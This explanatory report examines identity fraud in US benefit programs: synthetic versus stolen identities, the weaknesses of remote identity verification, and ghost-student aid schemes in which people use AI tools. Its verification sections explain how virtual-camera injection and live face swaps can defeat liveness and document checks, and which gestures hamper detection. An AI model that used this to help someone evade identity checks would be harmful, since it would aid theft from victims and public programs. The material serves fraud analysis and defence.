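At least one fraud group was also opening accounts automatically before the pandemic. In RegReport's *Man Admits in Florida to Scheme Using Fake Identities, Shell Companies* (2021), prosecutors describe a group that used computers to create synthetic identities and automatically open bank accounts and shell companies in their names. One member, Hasan Brown, pleaded guilty. The case casts doubt on the idea that groups need people to obtain enough accounts, though a bank may still refuse to release money from an account that was opened automatically.

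### Stolen identities and invented people

Most identity fraud in unemployment insurance used real people's identities. The Texas Workforce Commission said this was true of most of its suspected fraud, according to NBC DFW. SentiLink's *How Fraudsters Are Stealing So Much Unemployment Insurance Money* also attributes the fraud to stolen credentials. Victims' complaints also suggest that real identities were widely used. Nearly 400,000 people told the Federal Trade Commission in 2020 that someone had used their identity to claim government benefits, up from about 13,000 in 2019. But complaints can't show how common synthetic identities were, because an invented identity has no real owner to report its use.

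Socure's *Government Fraud Patterns Report* (2025) found that 79.7% of the attacks on government programs in the company's data used stolen identities and 20.3% used synthetic ones. Socure sells identity verification, and its data include only the attempts it recognized. The figures are not specific to unemployment insurance and do not show which attempts led to payments.

A better test uses Social Security records. For its June 2025 *Fraud Prevention Alert*, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal body that oversees relief spending, drew a random sample of people who had received money from three sets of pandemic programs. The Social Security Administration checked whether each person's Social Security number was real and matched their name and, where available, their date of birth. It found problems with 2,434 of the 150,000 unemployment records, or 1.6%. In 1,852 of these,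 the name did not match the number, and in 139 the number had never existed.

A thief who enters a victim's details correctly passes this check. A synthetic identity should normally fail it, because the number belongs to someone else or to nobody. The 1.6% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of paid unemployment records that used invented people. The real share is probably lower, because typing errors, nicknames, and thieves' mistakes in entering real victims' details also cause mismatches.

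The committee estimates that $9.8 billion in unemployment payments went to records with such problems. That is 7% to 10% of GAO's estimate of all unemployment fraud, so synthetic identities probably made up at most about a tenth of the total. Their share of identity fraud alone could be higher, because GAO's estimate also includes eligibility fraud. The committee does not try to separate synthetic from stolen identities, because it would need the true name and birth date behind each number, and Social Security returns only a code.

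### Why an invented worker is less useful than a stolen one

A synthetic identity takes time to build because the invented person starts with no history. Applying for credit can create a file at a credit bureau, and bank accounts and small debts repaid on time then make the person look established.

According to FDIC OIG's *Two Men Who Allegedly Used Synthetic Identities, Existing Shell Companies* (2020), Brown's group in Florida began around 2017 and used about 700 synthetic identities, along with stolen ones, to create bank accounts and shell companies. Prosecutors said the group originally targeted a bank in Texas. When Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which gave businesses forgivable loans to keep paying their workers, the group already had companies with invented owners. Prosecutors said it obtained more than $3 million from the program.

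None of this preparation creates a wage history, so an invented worker still fails the wage check in regular unemployment insurance unless the group also sets up a fake employer. PUA had no such check. PPP applicants were businesses, and a group could use a shell company to supply the paperwork.

The results of the Social Security check fit this explanation. The share of questionable records was 5.3% in PPP and 3.1% in the pandemic disaster loan program, compared with 1.6% in unemployment insurance. PPP's figure would probably have been higher if its application had asked for a date of birth, which was missing from 87% of the sampled records. The two loan programs together paid an estimated $69.6 billion to people with questionable records. But the unemployment sample doesn't separate PUA from regular benefits, so it can't show how much difference wage records made.

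Thieves probably also preferred stolen identities because they took less time and money. A group that wanted to claim benefits in California could spend years building an invented packer and a fake warehouse to employ her, or it could buy a real packer's details for a few dollars and use her existing wage record at no extra cost. However, the real packer might notice. In 2022 the IRS asked taxpayers to look out for tax forms showing unemployment benefits they had never received, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Thieves Hit on a New Scam* (2022). By then the thief could have had the money for more than a year.

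### After the pandemic programs ended

Maimon told Congress that the criminal infrastructure built during the pandemic outlasted the relief programs, and that groups have redirected it toward food benefits, tax refunds, health programs and student aid. Court records support part of this, but some groups were defrauding other programs before the pandemic. Rufai was filing false tax returns and hurricane claims in 2017, and Agari reports that Scattered Canary had already targeted Social Security, disaster relief and student aid. For these groups, unemployment insurance was an unusually profitable addition to the fraud they were already committing.

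Lawal is the clearest case of someone who continued committing fraud after PUA ended. He kept filing false tax returns until November 2022, more than a year later, but they earned him very little. A group that tries another program therefore may not succeed there.

For food and health benefits, the evidence comes mainly from Maimon, who describes markets for stolen data but does not trace a named unemployment fraud group into either program. The markets work in a similar way. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, thieves copy the details of benefit cards or trick recipients into revealing them. They sell the details online, and a separate service checks whether a card still has a balance. Another person then spends the money, often on easily resold goods such as baby formula. No one has to file a false application, because the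 household has already qualified. Many families discover the theft only when they try to buy food.

Stolen Medicare or Medicaid numbers are of little use without a company that can bill the government, so brokers sell patients' details to equipment suppliers, laboratories and home-care agencies. After patients in several states reported charges for equipment they had not requested, Maimon visited the Florida address of one supplier, Sunshine Senior Solutions, and found the office closed. The leasing manager said the company had left abruptly. Federal prosecutors allege that it and another company billed Medicare, Medicaid and other insurers for at least $3.76 billion, a figure that does not show how much they were paid. The case is still open.

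## How does remote identity verification work, and can it detect AI-generated faces and documents?

During the pandemic, most states started using outside companies to check claimants' identities. A thief with a stolen name and Social Security number then also needed a driver's license in the victim's name and a face to match it, and AI can now generate images of both.

Remote identity verification checks online that people are who they claim to be, usually by comparing a selfie with a photographed identity document. In public tests, a few commercial systems rejected nearly all the fakes while accepting most genuine people, but most document and liveness systems either accepted too many fakes or rejected too many genuine people. Very little public evidence covers how well these systems detect video that an attacker feeds straight into the software, which is the most direct way to use an AI-generated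 face.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the packer in Fresno has to prove her identity for a new claim. The service starts with *record matching*, comparing her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number with official records or commercial data based on them. The main US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires a search of death records. A match shows only that a person with these details probably exists, so this step stops many invented identities but not stolen ones. NIST does not let services verify identity with personal questions, such as one about a previous address, and thieves can often buy the answers.

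In the *document check*, she photographs her license. Software looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the barcode with the printed text. Passing suggests that the license is genuine, but it could still be stolen.

The *selfie comparison* then measures how closely her face resembles the portrait on the license. A match is only as reliable as the license. If a thief forges a license with the packer's name and his own photo, his selfie will match, and he will also pass any test for a live person. Only the earlier steps can catch this forgery, unless the service compares the selfie with the photo in the motor vehicle department's records, which NIST allows.

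A *liveness check* tests whether the camera is capturing a live person rather than a photo, mask or generated video. Passive checks analyse only the selfie, while active checks require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head. Neither can show why the person is in front of the camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of an attacker who poses as a potential employer and persuades someone to submit their identity documents. If the victim also takes the selfie, every image is genuine, so an AI detector can't catch the fraud.

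If the software rejects the packer, she may be able to join a video call with a trained employee or visit an office. An employee can consider things that software handles badly, such as a recent change of name. But a video call depends on the applicant's camera, so an attacker can fake the video. In an office, the employee sees her face and handles the license directly, so a thief would need a convincing physical forgery and someone willing to show up with it.

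None of these steps shows that she qualifies for benefits, which the eligibility check still has to establish.

### What the US standard requires

NIST finalized its standard, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. It has three identity assurance levels (IALs), which NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out in detail.

| Level | Main requirements | Where it can happen | Attacks NIST designed it to limit |
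|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of identity evidence; face comparison is optional | Online or in person | Automated mass enrolment, synthetic identities, use of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | Stronger or additional evidence, and proof that the applicant owns it | Online or in person | Also targeted attacks, basic forgeries and stolen documents |
| IAL3 | The same evidence as IAL2, plus a biometric sample such as a face image | In person, or at a kiosk the provider controls, with a trained employee | More advanced forgery, theft and social engineering |

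IAL2 does not require facial recognition. A provider can instead have an employee compare the faces, let the applicant log in to a digital account linked to their identity evidence, or mail a code to a confirmed address. A code mailed within the contiguous United States stays valid for up to 21 days. Mailed codes don't depend on anyone recognizing a generated image, and NIST considers them a reasonable deterrent to high-volume attacks because they slow attackers down. However, a relative could intercept the letter.

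NIST also limits how often the automated steps may fail. The document check may accept no more than 10% of fraudulent documents and reject no more than 10% of genuine ones. The face comparison may wrongly match two people at most once in 10,000 attempts, and fail to match a genuine applicant at most once in 100. No demographic group's error rate may be more than 25% higher than the overall rate. Fewer than 7% of impostors' attacks may get past the liveness check.

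These limits allow a lot of errors. A service that only just met the limits for documents and faces would reject about 11% of genuine applicants on their first attempt, if errors at the two steps were unrelated. This figure excludes the liveness check, for which NIST sets no limit on false rejections. Accepting one forgery in ten is also weak protection against a group that can keep trying with new identities. NIST requires providers to block automated attacks and recommends checks for many applications from one device, which should make repeated attempts harder.

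NIST's rules on injected and generated media set no minimum detection rate. Providers must look for signs that a video did not come from a real camera, and must analyse all submitted images and video for manipulation. They must also test their automated analysis on known fakes and tell client agencies, on request, how many it missed. On video calls, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. NIST recommends, but does not require, confirming that the camera itself is genuine.

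NIST acknowledges that every type of remote check is vulnerable to these attacks in some way. Certification is starting to account for them. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the NIST standard, added injection detection to its criteria in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

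In a presentation attack, someone puts a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video, in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, they feed false video into the verification software in place of the camera's stream. They can do this with, for example, a virtual camera, which is a program that the computer treats as an ordinary webcam.

A thief could show an AI-generated face to the camera on a screen or inject video of it in place of the camera feed. A screen can produce glare or a visible edge, which the liveness check may catch. Injected video doesn't have these clues, so the software has to find flaws in the generated face or detect that the stream did not come from a camera.

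The standard laboratory test, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks, in which a fake is placed in front of the sensor. Injection attacks bypass the sensor, so virtual cameras fall outside the test's scope, as Firc, Drtil and colleagues point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). NIST's 7% limit for liveness checks refers to this test, so a product can meet the limit without having been tested against injected video.

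Europe has a separate specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, published in 2025. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) reports that it defines attack methods and requires tests with genuine users. A European standard for identity proofing now requires independent testing under this specification. But *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, found no evaluation framework that covers both injection attacks and fakes shown to the camera. This makes it hard for an agency to compare a product that resists masks with one that resists injected video.

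### How a threshold trades one error for another

Most automated checks produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold for rejecting an applicant. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of impostors or fakes that pass the check, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine people it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers false acceptance but raises false rejection, while a better detector can lower both.

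Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) show in *Virtual camera detection* how steep this trade-off can be. They trained software to tell real cameras from virtual ones by how the camera behaved, without looking at the video. Their data came from 32,812 online sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks. The detector looked good on a common overall measure, scoring above 0.9 for area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

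The results at particular thresholds were much less encouraging. The last two columns below apply those results to a hypothetical 10,000 applicants, 200 of whom are attackers using virtual cameras.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Attackers accepted, out of 200 | Genuine applicants rejected, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 20 | 1,431 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 2 | 6,693 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | Fewer than 1 | 8,987 |

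Moving from the first row to the second would stop 18 more attackers and reject about 5,260 more genuine applicants, or nearly 300 for each additional attacker stopped. If half of the applicants were attackers, the same change would reject only about six genuine applicants for each one. The best threshold therefore depends on what share of applicants are attackers, which an agency may not know.

The strictest row is unreliable because the test set, a fifth of the data, would include about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of that is less than one session. The researchers describe the loosest setting as offering good usability, but it would turn away one in seven genuine claimants. They report that more training data improved the detector, and they recommend using it at a loose setting alongside other checks. That should catch more attacks than one check alone, but if claimants must pass every check,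 each one adds false rejections.

Rantahalvari and colleagues studied the movement of the phone, another signal that does not depend on the picture. People usually raise a phone to take a selfie and lower it afterwards, while a phone on a stand hardly moves. The researchers compared 375 selfies, taken by thirty people who were all seated and using the same model of phone, with 35 recordings that simulated attacks.

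One detection method rejected no genuine selfies but accepted 44% of the fakes on average. Another accepted 32% of the fakes but rejected 2.4% of the genuine selfies. Both caught all six recordings in which the phone was stationary. The hardest fakes to detect were 18 recordings of real hand movement with the timing shifted, and even the best method accepted about two thirds of them. None of the fakes was a real injection attack. An attacker who holds a phone normally while software replaces its video would produce genuine movement, so this signal could help only against some attacks.

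### Tests of commercial systems

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally and did not name them in the results. It set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each type of error.

Face comparison did best in the DHS RIVR test. The test involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three failed to match more than half of genuine users.

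The median system wrongly matched impostors to victims 11 times as often when the two were demographically similar, and only seven of the 16 systems kept this error acceptably low. A group with thousands of stolen identities could choose victims who resemble the person in front of the camera, so a test that pairs people at random will make a system look safer than it is.

Document and liveness checks did worse. The table combines counts from two Biometric Update reports, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

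| Type of check | Systems tested | Met the standard for stopping fakes | Met the standard for accepting genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Only one document system met both standards. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a system that rejects more people is not necessarily more secure. Weak document checks matter because a thief who puts their own face on a forged license needs to fool only the document and record checks.

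The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and a Homeland Security Investigations laboratory helped supply the fraudulent ones. The results don't separate AI-generated documents from other fakes. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tests AI forgery more directly, using several publicly available image generators. The generators could copy a document's general appearance but not its structure or forensic details, and Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forensic-quality forgeries.

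That is only partly reassuring, because a remote check examines only an image of the document, and five of the seven systems in the DHS test already accepted too many fakes. A generated license might pass even if it isn't of forensic quality. Image generators have also had most of a year to improve since Vinogradov's paper.

Most vendors of passive liveness systems seem to have favoured accepting people over stopping fakes. The one product that met both standards accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a passive check can do both well, at least against the presentation attacks in the test. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit.

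### Poor light and unsupervised selfies

An identity check that works in a laboratory may fail in a dimly lit home. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with 634 paid volunteers, three smartphones and nine commercial passive liveness systems. The vendors configured their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

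| Conditions | Average share of genuine users rejected | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Office brightness, with an automatic app and no staff help | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 14% | 1 of 9 |

A few bad systems pull these averages up. The median rejection rates were much lower, at roughly 0%, 2% and 4%. But claimants cannot choose which system their state buys. One system rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of people in low light on one of the phones. Another rejected up to 44% even in office light.

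The researchers didn't test low light and automatic capture together. Someone applying for benefits at home in the evening could easily face both, so the false rejection rate in practice may be higher than any in the table. But applicants can often move to a brighter room and try again if the service tells them what went wrong.

The study measured only false rejections. A system that accepted every image would have earned a perfect score, so the one product whose false rejection rate stayed below 3% throughout may not be good at stopping fakes.

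### Live face swaps

The most direct evidence here on injected AI-generated faces comes from Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, who ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions. In the other 72, face-swap software replaced their faces with someone else's and sent the altered video to the verification system through a virtual camera. The researchers used two face-swap tools and 24 target identities, matched to the volunteers' gender and ethnic group to make the swaps more convincing.

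In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then followed five to nine random instructions, such as turning their head, smiling or covering an eye. The system checked whether they did each action in time and searched the video for signs of manipulation.

The full system wrongly accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and wrongly rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few errors. If every session were independent, the plausible range would be 0.3% to 10% for false acceptances and 3% to 26% for false rejections. The uncertainty is greater than that because the same six people, all from one broad ethnic group, supplied every session.

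The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. In real use, a genuine claimant who is slow to follow instructions would fail such a check, so the 11.1% figure may be too low. Some attacks may also have timed out, in which case the system would stop more attacks than expected from the 2.8% figure.

To see whether the gestures helped, the researchers looked separately at one detector that scores each video frame for manipulation. Its developers had not trained it on either face-swap tool. While the volunteers held still, its AUC was 0.878, meaning it would rate a random genuine session as more suspicious than a random attack about 12% of the time. Averaging its scores over all the gestures raised the AUC to 0.988 and lowered that figure to about 1%.

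This is a large improvement, but the gestures may not account for all of it. The still segment lasted only two seconds, while the second score averaged at least five further segments, and averaging more video reduces random error. Individual gesture types did much worse than the averaged score, with AUCs from 0.840 to 0.943, compared with 0.847 and 0.910 for holding still against the two tools. A fairer comparison would use an equally long recording of someone sitting still.

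Some gestures may make face swaps harder to detect. When volunteers covered part of their face, the detector was worse at recognizing one tool's swaps than when they held still. This raises doubts about NIST's advice to have applicants move objects in front of their faces on video calls. The finding is tentative because it was one of eight such comparisons. An employee watching the call might also notice something the detector missed. Head turns looked more promising against both tools, but the differences were within the margin of error.

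Attack sessions also took about a second longer than genuine ones to complete each action. Response time alone, with an AUC of 0.732, was much worse than the video at telling the two apart. A slow connection or an applicant who needs longer to understand an instruction could cause a similar delay.

Every attack in the study required a volunteer in front of a webcam. A prerecorded fake can't follow unpredictable instructions, but a live face swap can because it copies the movements of the person behind it. A gesture check that fails to recognize the fake can still limit how many attempts a fraud group makes, because someone has to sit through each session. That limit would disappear if software could generate a face that followed the instructions without a person, an attack that Firc and colleagues did not test.

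## Has AI already been used to defraud benefit programs?

Federal officials allege that AI has already been used to defraud benefit programs, most clearly in student aid. They describe fraud groups that use AI to fill in applications, complete coursework and imitate students in online classes. People still do much of the work in these schemes, and public accounts do not establish that an AI agent has run one from application to payment.

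### How a ghost student gets paid

A *ghost student* is a false enrolment, usually under a stolen identity, made to collect student aid. Suppose a thief has bought the personal details of the packer in Fresno. He opens a federal student aid account in her name and files the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), the form US students use to apply for federal grants and loans. He also applies to a community college in her name. If the college admits her, it receives the aid, deducts tuition and fees, and refunds the rest to an account the thief controls.

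The packer would be an especially good target if she had gone straight to work after high school. Thieves usually choose people with this background because the Education Department has no college record to check the application against, according to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid until data patterns gave them away* (2026).

Ghost student fraud takes more work after the application than an early Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claim did. The fake student has to look active long enough to collect the aid, so a person or program has to log in to classes and hand in assignments. Student aid is therefore a useful test of what AI adds, because those assignments can include essays, which a script that only fills in forms can't write.

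But people can do the coursework too. Mwakilishi, a small Kenyan news site, reports that fraud groups hired academic writers in Kenya to attend online classes and complete assignments for relatively small fees. A ghost student's first payment was only about $1,000, but one who got past the first semester could qualify for loans of up to $10,000, so a group could pay a writer and still make a large profit.

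The U.S. Department of Justice describes a $16 million fraud in Detroit that used more than 1,000 fake students over a decade. Its organizer has pleaded guilty. A scheme that long must have started years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this type of fraud was possible without modern AI, though AI may have made the coursework easier to complete.

### Operation Ghostbusters

On October 29, 2026, the Justice Department announced the first charges from Operation Ghostbusters, a national investigation of ghost students. Prosecutors accuse five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey of conspiring with people abroad to take a combined $2.9 million. The schemes were apparently unrelated, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026).

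The charges include wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and stealing government property. At the time of the announcement, the Nebraska defendant had pleaded not guilty, the three in New Jersey had not entered pleas, and the Virginia indictment was still sealed.

Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald said at the press conference that perpetrators use AI to fill out applications and complete coursework, so that the ghost student seems to be attending. Some also create "the appearance of a fake student in an online classroom", according to Money Talks News' *'Operation Ghostbusters'* (2026). These claims describe the fraud in general, and McDonald's reported remarks don't connect any particular use of AI to any of the five defendants.

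Published details about individual defendants mostly concern people and bank accounts. The Nebraska defendant is a 23-year-old nursing assistant in Lincoln who faces ten federal charges, according to Adcox (2026), in *Lincoln Man Faces Federal Charges in Student Aid Fraud Investigation*. According to court records cited in ABC News' *'It's appalling'* (2026), he told his roommate that he was working with two brothers in Kenya. He allegedly enrolled in colleges, received their checks, and sent the brothers as much as 70% of the money. He then allegedly tried to recruit the roommate, who reported him to the authorities.

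If this account is accurate, the partner in the United States kept at least 30%. This is a rare indication of what a group pays someone to receive the money, which the evidence on pandemic fraud does not show. It is only one alleged arrangement, and the share also covered some of the enrolment work, but it suggests that the group paid far more for receiving the money than for the coursework, which AI could do. The roommate's report also shows a risk of using people, since each new recruit may go to the police.

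Blair and Barlow (2026) report in *Northern Virginia man accused of stealing $1.4M in international 'ghost student' loan* that prosecutors in Virginia accuse a man of helping to steal $1.4 million. He is probably the defendant who, according to TechSpot, received more than 700 fraudulent refunds through accounts at several financial institutions. The refunds averaged about $2,060. TechSpot also reports that dozens of Americans opened accounts to serve as money mules.

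The Justice Department seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a network of Kenyan nationals. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the department called it the first international seizure of its kind in Kenya. In early December, Kenyan police arrested five people over an alleged $1.8 million fraud. McClallen's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that the money allegedly passed through mule accounts, cryptocurrency and companies in both countries before the suspects spent it on vehicles, land and other property.

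This evidence best fits schemes run by people who used AI tools for some tasks. McDonald's description fits a person who pastes each assignment into a chatbot equally well as an agent that opens, answers and submits assignments without supervision. The fake presence in a classroom could mean posts on a discussion board, a prerecorded video or a live face swap, and a live face swap still requires a person in front of a camera.

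Analysts at the Education Department's Office of Inspector General noticed suspicious patterns in student aid data, and the FBI then traced the money to bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The investigation did not depend on recognizing AI, because hundreds of refunds had reached one person and a convincing AI-written essay would not have hidden them.

### How much have ghost students stolen?

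As with pandemic unemployment fraud, the published totals measure different things. The table combines figures from ABC News, TechSpot, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) and The Week's *'Ghost students' are stealing millions in student aid*.

| Figure | Produced by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 million | Justice Department, October 2026 | Money that the first five defendants allegedly took |
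| Over $32 million | FBI, October 2026 | Losses identified so far in similar schemes |
| Nearly $90 million | Education Department, 2025 | Aid that the department found it had paid out fraudulently |
| About $130 million | Justice Department, October 2026 | Losses if all of the more than 830,000 suspect accounts are ghost students |
| Over $350 million | Education Department's inspector general | Ghost student fraud uncovered over five years |
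| Over $1 billion | Education Department, December 2025 | Attempted fraud that the department says it stopped in 2025 |

Officials described the $130 million loss with more certainty in November than in October. In October they reported more than 830,000 "potentially fraudulent" student aid accounts and estimated losses of close to $130 million if all of them belonged to ghost students. In November Heith Janke, who heads the FBI's criminal division, told ABC News that the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent accounts that had been used to steal more than $130 million. Investigators may have confirmed more accounts by then, but Janke's reported comments don't mention that. The October description is safer to use because it includes the assumption behind the estimate.

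Most of the 830,000 accounts can't have received much money. The $130 million total works out to about $157 per account, far less than a typical refund. In one case that TechSpot cites, a person received more than $1 million linked to just over 300 fake student accounts, or about $3,300 each. At that rate, 39,000 accounts, fewer than one in twenty, would produce the whole $130 million. The rest may have failed at a later step or may never have been used after they were opened. Opening accounts is easy to automate, so a script that did little else could have opened the 830,000.

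The inspector general's $350 million is larger partly because it covers five years of ghost student fraud in general, an average of $70 million a year. Jason Williams, who heads the office's investigations, said the total included only fraud that investigators knew about and had adjudicated. ABC News also cites officials as saying that losses are "hundreds of millions of dollars each year". That would be several times the $70 million average, and ABC News gives no calculation for it. McDonald's own estimate was much lower, potentially several hundred million dollars in total since at least 2021.

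California is the clearest example of the difference between attempted fraud and losses. The state's 116 community colleges identified 31.4% of applications as fraudulent in 2024. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports losses of about $10 million in federal money and $3 million in state money. Most of the flagged applications apparently never led to a payment, and some may have come from genuine applicants.

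The applications caused harm even though the dollar loss was low. Staff had to sort through them, and a ghost student can take the last place in a class that a real student needs to graduate. California's colleges have since started using AI to screen applicants. Gerut (2025) reports in *AI tracked down nearly 80,000 'ghost students' trying to enroll in California* that it identified nearly 80,000 ghost students.

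This volume is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI. Blake writes that automated systems can submit an application in seconds, while a person might previously have needed 20 to 30 minutes, but an ordinary script can do that too. Some of the high-volume fraud was also crude in ways that a capable agent would presumably have avoided. Fortune (2025) gives an example from Jordan Burris of Socure, which sells identity verification, in which more than 400 aid applications at one college led back to a handful of recycled phone numbers.

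### The $1 billion in prevented fraud

In December 2025 the Education Department announced that it had prevented more than $1 billion in student aid fraud since January. It credited new controls, including mandatory identity checks for certain first-time applicants. It said the fraudsters included international rings and "AI bots pretending to be students".

In its announcement, the department didn't explain how it counted the $1 billion or give the number of blocked applications or the average award. The simplest method would be to multiply the number of blocked applications by the aid each would have received. The department did report finding almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week of checks in June. If those accounted for the whole total, each would represent about $6,700, a plausible amount of aid for a year. The department may have used a different method, but with this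 one, a week of flagged identities could be enough to produce a $1 billion estimate.

Any such method treats every blocked application as money saved. Some of those applications would have failed anyway, because the college would have rejected them or the ghost student would have dropped out before payment. California's experience suggests that this could be true of most of them, although applying to a college comes before requesting federal aid. If a thief tried different names until one worked, each blocked attempt could count as a separate saving. A genuine student who gave up when asked for identification could also count as a saving. California's EDD made a similar mistake when it counted unemployment claimants as fraudsters if they didn't respond to its requests.

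The other totals also suggest that most of the $1 billion probably measures attempted fraud rather than savings. It is more than 11 times the roughly $90 million that the department found it had paid out, and about 14 times the yearly average of the fraud that its inspector general had uncovered. Investigators surely miss some fraud, and it could have grown rapidly without the new checks. But for the whole $1 billion to be a real saving, thieves would have had to become many times more successful within a year.

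The U.S. Department of Education also had a political interest in a large number. In its announcement, it blamed the Biden administration for verifying the identity of fewer than 1% of students and credited the Trump administration with fixing the problem. The department reported a much smaller figure at a fraud summit, where it said its inspector general's investigations had led to more than $35 million in restitution, fines, recoveries and similar results over 12 months. That figure comes from completed cases, so each dollar can be traced to a specific one. It does not measure prevented fraud, because a check that works leaves no case to investigate.

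The announcement's statements about bots are just as hard to check. The department says more than $40 million of the $90 million went to companies that used bots disguised as fake students. It doesn't say whether the bots only submitted forms, which would make them scripts, or took part in classes for weeks, in which case they might have been agents. Another $30 million went out in the names of dead people, a fraud that requires no AI and that a comparison with death records should catch.

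### The 2026 identity screening

In its first checks in 2025, the department flagged suspicious applicants, and colleges had to verify their identities. In August 2025 it said it would flag about 300,000 applications for the fall semester because they had patterns that made fraud likely, according to Diya TV (2026). If even 2% of those applicants were genuine, about 6,000 real students had to prove their identity around the start of term.

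The department then moved part of the check into the FAFSA itself. The new system, which it scheduled for April 2026, screens forms as applicants submit them and asks applicants it flags as suspicious to verify their identity in real time. The aim was to catch fraud earlier and reduce the work for colleges. ScamWatchHQ (2026), a small anonymous consumer site and a weak source, gives the most detailed account of what happens next. According to the site, the department rejects the form if an applicant fails or skips a step, and colleges don't have to act unless a genuine student contacts them. From May 3, colleges could help such students through an older identity check.

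This saves colleges from chasing thousands of thieves, but genuine students who are rejected have to fix the problem themselves. Suppose the packer applies to college for the first time. Verification fails because her phone's camera is poor, and she is rejected. She has to understand that the problem is her identity, not her eligibility, and then find out that the college can help. A student whose parents went to college, or who has a school counsellor, is more likely to know whom to ask. If she does nothing, the college can't distinguish her from a thief who doesn't respond.

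She could also have trouble because a thief has already used her name. She was a good target because she had no college record, and that might also make her own application look more suspicious, although the department does not publish the patterns it searches for.

The department also planned to screen forms for the 2026–27 academic year that students had submitted before the new system started. A student who thought the application was finished could therefore still be rejected months later. Anyone rejected before May 3 may have had to wait until the colleges could help.

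By June 2026 the department had blocked another $150 million, according to The College Fix's *Secretary of Education Linda McMahon hailed as 'anti-fraud warrior'* (2026). Officials had aimed to stop a further $1 billion with the April measures. The $150 million has the same weakness as the earlier total, because it counts money the department considered suspicious. Judging the screening would require knowing how many rejected applicants later proved they were genuine and how many gave up. A dollar total doesn't show either number, and it rises whenever the system rejects a real student.

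Identity checks do benefit victims, however. Tony Rice, a cybersecurity professional in Wisconsin, learned from an investigator that someone had enrolled him in a college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name. The loans threatened his credit within weeks, and he had to get them removed or repay them. A successful identity check at the application stage would have prevented this.

Victims who try to fix the problem may struggle to reach anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) interviewed Chaw, who had seen someone type messages under his first and last name. He called the Social Security Administration to report the theft and spent five hours on hold without reaching a person. In March 2025, the federal government had fired more than 300 people from the office that runs student aid. The Education Department's inspector general had also lost more than 20% of its staff since the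 previous October. These cuts matter for genuine applicants too, because stricter screening produces more mistakes that staff have to correct.

Congress may make the checks permanent. In June 2026 the House passed the No Aid for Ghost Students Act, 249 to 172, and by the end of November Congress was still considering it. The bill would require the department to screen every FAFSA for signs of identity fraud. A flagged applicant would have to appear in person or on live video before a college could pay out any aid. Live video is more convenient for a student who lives far from campus, but a face swap could defeat it.

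### How strong is the evidence in other programs?

Outside student aid, the evidence is vaguer. In a survey by Evermore and Parker, state unemployment agencies said that fraudsters use AI, but the early findings don't show how. Older cases of mass filing are not evidence that fraudsters used modern AI. Fatiu Lawal, for example, stopped filing false tax returns in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out.

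The table grades the main claims by the simplest arrangement that would explain them.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI fills out student aid applications and completes coursework | Justice Department, when announcing charges | People using AI tools; agents are possible |
| "AI bots" pose as students | Education Department, when claiming credit for stopping them | Scripts or AI, with too little detail to tell |
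| Automated systems submit applications in seconds | Blake, in Newsweek | Scripts |
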